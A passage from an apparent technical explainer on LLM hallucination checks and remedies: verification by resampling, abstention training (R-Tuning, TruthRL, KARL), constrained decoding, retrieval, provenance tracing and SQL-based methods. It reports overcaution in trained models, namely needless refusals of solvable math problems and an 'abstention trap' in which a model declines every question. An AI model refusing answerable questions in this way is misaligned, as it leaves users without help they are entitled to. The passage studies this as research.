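*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* lists chain of verification among ways to reduce hallucinations. The model drafts an answer, turns the draft's claims into questions, answers them itself and revises the draft where the answers disagree with it. If a draft biography says Conti was born in Rome, one of the questions would be "Where was Conti born?"

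One reason the model may repeat its error is snowballing, where one error leads to another. This can happen if the draft is still in the prompt. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how errors follow one another in long answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims. With Qwen3 8B, 29% of the claims after a supported claim were unsupported, compared with about half of those after an unsupported one. The later errors were also harder to detect. Across four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was about 30% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a series.

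The other reason is that the model may make the same error each time it is asked. Asking each question in a new prompt prevents snowballing, but this kind of error will probably recur, and the check will then seem to confirm the draft.

Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree works better than asking it whether a claim is true. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, turned these into questions and had GPT-4 answer each one three more times. Disagreement among the answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that, on all seven benchmarks, agreement among different models also identified right answers better than a single model judging its own candidate answers. Those benchmarks were mostly reasoning problems, though, and on Colombian law a vote among 15 models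 did worse than the best model alone.

### What each check catches and costs

The costs below are for one answer, except that SelfCheckGPT's is for a passage of eight sentences, the average length in its test.

| Check | Can catch | Misses | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Few errors in recent tests | Most errors | None, or one |
| Token probabilities | Answers with a low probability | Confident errors | None for one answer; ten samples in Pawar and colleagues' version |
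| Classifier on hidden states | Errors like those in its training examples, including some stable ones | Many errors in new subjects | None, but it needs marked answers and access to the model |
| SelfCheckGPT | Details that vary between samples | Stable errors | 20 passages and 160 comparisons |
| Semantic entropy | Short answers that vary in meaning | Stable errors | 10 answers and 18 to 90 short comparisons |
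| Majority voting | Scattered errors | Cases where a wrong answer is the most common | One per extra vote |
| Neutral context | Errors that change with the context | Errors that are stable in every context | About 60 answers, plus the added sentences and comparisons |
| Chain of verification | Errors that the model doesn't repeat when asked separately | Errors that it repeats | One per question, plus two |
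| Second model | Errors that the second model doesn't share | Shared errors | At least one, to the other model |

Checking a large set of records this way is expensive. GPTKB v1.5 cost $14,136 to generate, so getting ten more answers to every prompt would add about $141,000 at the same price, not counting the cost of comparing them. Repeating each prompt only once, as in Kalai and colleagues' test, would double the original cost and still expose most guesses.

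## How much do training to abstain and access to real records help?

Repeated sampling detects guesses only after a model has made them. Developers can train the model to abstain when it would otherwise guess, which mainly replaces wrong answers with abstentions. They can also give it real records, so that it guesses less and can correctly answer questions it would otherwise get wrong.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

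To train a model to abstain, developers first have to find out what it doesn't know. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a model each question in a training set once and checked its answer against the answer key. They added "I am sure" to the correct answer if the model had got the question right and "I am unsure" if it hadn't, then fine-tuned the model on the results. A variant asked each question ten times and marked the half with the most varied answers as unsure, which didn't require the key.

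Training early LLaMA models to abstain had mixed results on unfamiliar topics. The 13-billion-parameter model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than after ordinary fine-tuning (an average precision of 77.3 against 64.1), but the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse (74.6 against 78.1).

Later researchers retested a stricter form of R-Tuning, in which "I don't know" replaces the answer to every question the model can't answer, and found that it led to many needless refusals. Llama 3.1 8B solved 83.0% of a set of school mathematics problems before this training, but declined to answer 91.3% of the same set afterward.

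Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used reinforcement learning instead. The rewards match AA-Omniscience's scoring, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and training makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage, which compares its reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

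$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

This calculation for groups of four answers shows why abstentions need a reward of their own:

| Group of four answers | Advantage of abstaining, TruthRL rewards | Advantage if abstaining also costs a point |
|---|---|---|
| Three wrong, one abstention | +1.73 | 0 |
| One right, two wrong, one abstention | +0.30 | −0.58 |
| Three right, one abstention | −1.73 | −1.73 |

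With the TruthRL rewards, the model learns to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong and to answer those it usually gets right. If the reward penalises abstentions as much as errors, abstaining never scores better than answering, and in the experiments the model almost stopped abstaining.

TruthRL avoided R-Tuning's collapse on mathematics: the model trained with TruthRL declined only 2.7% of the problems and solved 84.6%. On four sets of factual questions, answered without retrieved documents, TruthRL cut Llama's wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5% of all questions, while right answers fell from 32.1% to 31.0%.

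### The abstention trap

The same rewards can also lead a model to stop answering. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and in all of them abstaining earns the higher reward. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls the result the abstention trap. In one of the paper's runs, a model trained with TruthRL's rewards soon abstained on every question. It then stopped learning, because all its responses received the same reward.

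Their own method, KARL, bases the reward on what the model seems to know at the time. Abstaining loses a point, as a wrong answer does, if at least one answer in the group is right, and earns a point if none is. In the first of two stages, KARL rewards only right answers on half of the training questions, so that the model learns to recall what it can before it learns to decline.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The last two columns are net scores per 100 questions, calculated from the other figures:

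| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Penalty of 1 per error | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −17 | −127 |
| Right answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 13 | −75 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 18.4% | 56.8% | 6 | −30 |
| TruthRL | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23 | 0 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26 | −7 |

KARL does best with a penalty of 1 and TruthRL with a penalty of 3. One reason may be that KARL penalises abstaining even if only one answer in the group was right, perhaps by luck. Compared with training for right answers only, KARL lowered the error rate by 27 points but also lowered the rate of right answers by 14 points, so it lost about one right answer for every two errors it avoided. At least a quarter of the answers that the TruthRL and KARL models gave were still wrong.

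The size of the reward also has to be chosen carefully. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained search agents with different fixed rewards for declining. With no reward, an agent trained from scratch declined 1.2% of questions and answered 63.6% correctly. With a reward of just 0.05, it declined 99.9% and answered none correctly. Other settings gave a better balance. In one, an agent declined 20.3% of questions and still answered 62.7% correctly.

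### Recent drops in commercial models

Google's models now invent far fewer answers on AA-Omniscience than they did a year ago. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports a hallucination rate of 91% for Gemini 3 Flash, and Search Engine World's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Fast Answers Are Not the Same as Honest Answers* reports 61% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In April 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20. By November, Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%. The test's questions changed in between, but that can hardly explain such a large drop.

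Greater knowledge can't explain it either, because right answers don't count towards the rate. Argon must be declining nearly all the questions it can't answer. Rewards like those in TruthRL could produce this behaviour, but Google does not appear to have said how it trained Argon to abstain. CCStartup notes that Google, unlike its main rivals, doesn't report hallucination rates.

### Restricting answers to real names

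Another approach leaves the model's training alone and limits what it can write to a list of real names. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, do this in three steps:

1. Software retrieves a list of candidate answers from a knowledge base. For a question about a footballer's teams, the list contains every team that the knowledge base gives for any player.
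2. It arranges the names as a tree of tokens, in which names that begin alike share a branch. After "Paris", for example, the tree might continue only to "Saint-Germain FC" and "FC".
3. As the model writes, software blocks every token that doesn't continue a branch. At the end of a name, the model can stop or write a separator and begin another.

The test used YAGO-QA, a set of 19,137 questions built from YAGO, a cleaned-up subset of Wikidata. For Llama 3.1 70B, F1 rose from 32.3% to 46.0%. On a harder set of more specialised questions, it rose from 8.7% to 32.0%.

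Much of this gain comes from spelling and format. The scoring required an exact match, so the unrestricted model got no credit for giving the material of an arch in New York as "marble" when the key said "Tuckahoe marble". The study was designed to measure what models know, not to reduce fabrication, and the figures don't show how many invented names the method prevented. Consistent names are still useful to someone filling a database, and would have prevented the mismatch between "IT" and "ITA" that broke joins in Galois.

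The method can't prevent a false link between two real names. In the researchers' example, the model lists Lionel Messi's teams as Inter Miami, Paris Saint-Germain, FC Barcelona and the Spanish national team. All four teams exist, but Messi played for Argentina, not Spain. A list of real cities would contain both Rome and Florence, so BERT-large would still give Conti's birthplace as Rome. Wrong objects of this kind were also the most common fault in GPTKB v1.5.

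Restricting the model's answers to a list of team names can create errors. If the right name is missing from the list, the model can't give it. And unless the list includes an "unknown" entry, the model has to name a real team even for a player who doesn't exist.

### Retrieval

Retrieval gives the model real text to work from. A typical system works as follows:

1. Beforehand, software splits a collection of documents into passages and computes an embedding for each.
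2. When a question arrives, software computes an embedding for it, or for a search query that the model writes, and finds the passages with the most similar embeddings. Many systems also match keywords.
3. Software adds the best few passages to the prompt.
4. The model writes an answer, often with references to the passages.

The model still generates its answer, but if a passage in its prompt gives a film's running time as 143 minutes, the model is much more likely to give that number.

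Wei and colleagues tested the same models with and without retrieved documents. The table gives averages over four sets of questions:

| Model | Documents | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with TruthRL | No | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with TruthRL | Yes | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |
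| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with TruthRL | No | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with TruthRL | Yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Documents alone made Qwen much more accurate but didn't reduce Llama's errors. Llama declined fewer questions when it had documents, and it got some of the extra ones right and some wrong. Combining documents with training to abstain works best. The training removed most of the wrong answers, and the documents then let the models answer many of the questions they would otherwise have declined.

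These are small models from 2024. Current models know more, so documents probably add less on well-known subjects. Documents should still help a great deal on obscure ones, as real search results did for the small models that Fan and colleagues tested on SimpleQA. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) covers newer models and includes a closed-book test and a test with web search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives the best overall score as 68.8%, for Gemini 3 Pro, but that score also covers tests with supplied documents and images, so it doesn't show how much search adds.

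### What still goes wrong with real documents

A search can miss the passage that matters. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, measured this on five collections of documents by giving GPT-4o only the tenth of each text that best matched the question. Depending on the collection, GPT-4o gave the same answer as with the full text in 49% to 78% of cases. With a hundredth of the text, the range was 9% to 23%.

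Training a model to abstain reduces wrong answers when the documents don't help. Wei and colleagues picked out difficult questions that almost no method could answer, even with documents. Models trained only for accuracy were wrong on nearly all of them, while the TruthRL model declined to answer 84.5% and was wrong on 15.5%.

A model can also misread the right passage. Lin and colleagues report that accuracy is often below 75% when models process legal, medical and financial data, even with the source text in the prompt.

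If a document is false, a model that reads it correctly will repeat the error, as some chatbots may have done with the invented disease bixonimania. Training to abstain is unlikely to help in this case, because the model has a clear source for its answer.

Finally, a citation may not support the claim it accompanies. Lin and colleagues asked three models which sentences of a text their answers came from, then gave each model only those sentences and asked the question again. GPT-4o reached the same answer 74% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 65% and Gemini 2 Flash 53%. When the answer changes, a reader can't rely on the cited sentences to check the first answer, though it may still be true.

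### Tracing an answer to its source

The record of where a value in a database came from is called its provenance. Lin and colleagues define something similar for generated answers. If a model $L$ gives an answer to question $Q$ from a text $T$, a selection of sentences $P$ from that text is verifiable provenance if

$$L(P, Q) \equiv L(T, Q),$$

where $\equiv$ means that the two answers have the same meaning. The provenance is minimal if removing any one of its sentences changes the answer.

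The researchers work with journalists who are building a database of police use of force in California from about 1.5 million pages of records. In one case, a model has to find an officer's name in a 35-page document. Provenance may let a journalist check the name by reading a few sentences instead of all 35 pages.

Finding those sentences by removing one at a time and asking again took over two hours for scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens, and cost more than 100 times as much as the original question. The researchers' system, BLIP, first finds a small part of the text that gives the same answer and then trims it. This costs about as much as the original question, and the selected sentences always reproduce the answer.

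But getting the same answer from the extract doesn't prove that the answer is correct. A model that misreads a sentence in the full document will probably misread it again in the extract. And if the model learned to associate the question with an answer during training, it might give that answer whatever the extract contains. The reader still has to check that the extracted sentences support the claim, but has much less to read.

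### Letting the database supply the rows

When the records are already in a database, the model can translate the user's question into SQL and the database returns the rows, so the model doesn't have to write the values itself. This is the reverse of Galois, in which the user writes the SQL and the model supplies the rows.

The main risk is then that the model writes a wrong query. If it leaves out the condition on the year when asked for Kurosawa's long films of the 1950s, the results will include *Red Beard*, which is real and long enough but came out in 1965. Such an error can be hard to notice in the results, but it is visible in the query, which is usually short. The user can then correct the query and run it again.

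A plain SQL query also can't answer a question that needs information the tables lack. Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SEMA-SQL* with 120 questions, most of which required outside knowledge or an interpretation of text. With plain SQL, four models got 25% to 34% right. These scores are weak evidence of how models do on ordinary queries, because the test was designed to go beyond what SQL can do.

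### Filling gaps in real tables

SEMA-SQL adds the missing step by letting a query call a language model for particular values. One test question asks how many students took a test at schools in counties with more than two million people. The database has the schools, the counties and the numbers of students, but not the populations. The system therefore works as follows:

1. A model writes a query that combines ordinary database operations with a request for each county's population.
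2. Software rearranges the query to reduce the number of requests, for example by filtering out rows first.
3. The database does the filtering, joining and adding up, and the model supplies the populations from its parametric knowledge.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 89.2% of the questions correctly this way, GPT-5 83.3%, Gemini 3 81.7% and the open model Qwen3 76.7%. An older method, which fills in the missing column for whole tables before running the query, got at most 13.3% right, partly because it ran out of time on large tables.

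The researchers blame false parametric knowledge for wrong answers to 5 of the 120 questions with Claude (4.1%), 7 with GPT-5 (5.8%), 8 with Gemini (6.6%) and 11 with Qwen3 (9.1%). Together with the other kinds of error, these add up to each model's total of wrong answers.

The error rate per value could be much lower or much higher than the rate per question. If a question needs 40 values and one false value makes the answer wrong, an error rate of 0.1% per value would lead to wrong answers on about 4% of such questions. But an answer can also be right when the values behind it are false. For example, a model can get a county's population wrong by half a million and still correctly place it above two million. Some questions also need no outside facts, only a judgement about text in the table, so the error rate among questions that do need outside facts must be higher than the overall rate.

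Only five of Claude's 13 wrong answers came from false facts. In six others, Claude misunderstood the question or what it had to supply, and in the remaining two, the software couldn't read its output.

One of the paper's examples shows how such an error can enter a query. To find schools in the San Francisco Bay Area, the system had the model write a list of nine counties into the query, which avoided asking it about each of 57 rows. The list includes Santa Cruz and omits Napa, whereas the usual nine-county definition does the reverse. Anyone who reads the query can spot and fix this, which would be much harder if the same mistake were spread over 57 separate judgements.

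### The methods compared

The figures below come from different tests and models, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | Errors removed | Cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to abstain (TruthRL, Llama 3.1 8B) | Wrong answers fell from 53% to 21% of questions | Extra training; the model declined nearly half of the questions | Confident errors and needless refusals |
| Decoding restricted to real names | Names that aren't on the list | A complete list, and control over how the model picks tokens | False links between real names; forced answers |
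| Retrieval alone | Wrong answers fell from 61% to 47% for Qwen2.5 7B but not at all for Llama 3.1 8B | A search and a longer prompt for each question | Missed, misread or false documents |
| Retrieval with training to abstain | Wrong answers fell from 53% to 19% for Llama 3.1 8B | Both of the above | The same as for retrieval, but with fewer guesses |
| Model writes SQL, database supplies rows | Invented rows and values | About 1,800 to 4,300 tokens per question | Wrong queries; errors and gaps in the database |
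| SEMA-SQL | Many failures caused by gaps in the tables | About 25,000 to 46,000 tokens per question | Wrong queries; false values from the model's memory |
| Tracing answers with BLIP | None directly, but errors become easier to find | About as much as the original question | Misreadings that recur; a person still has to check |
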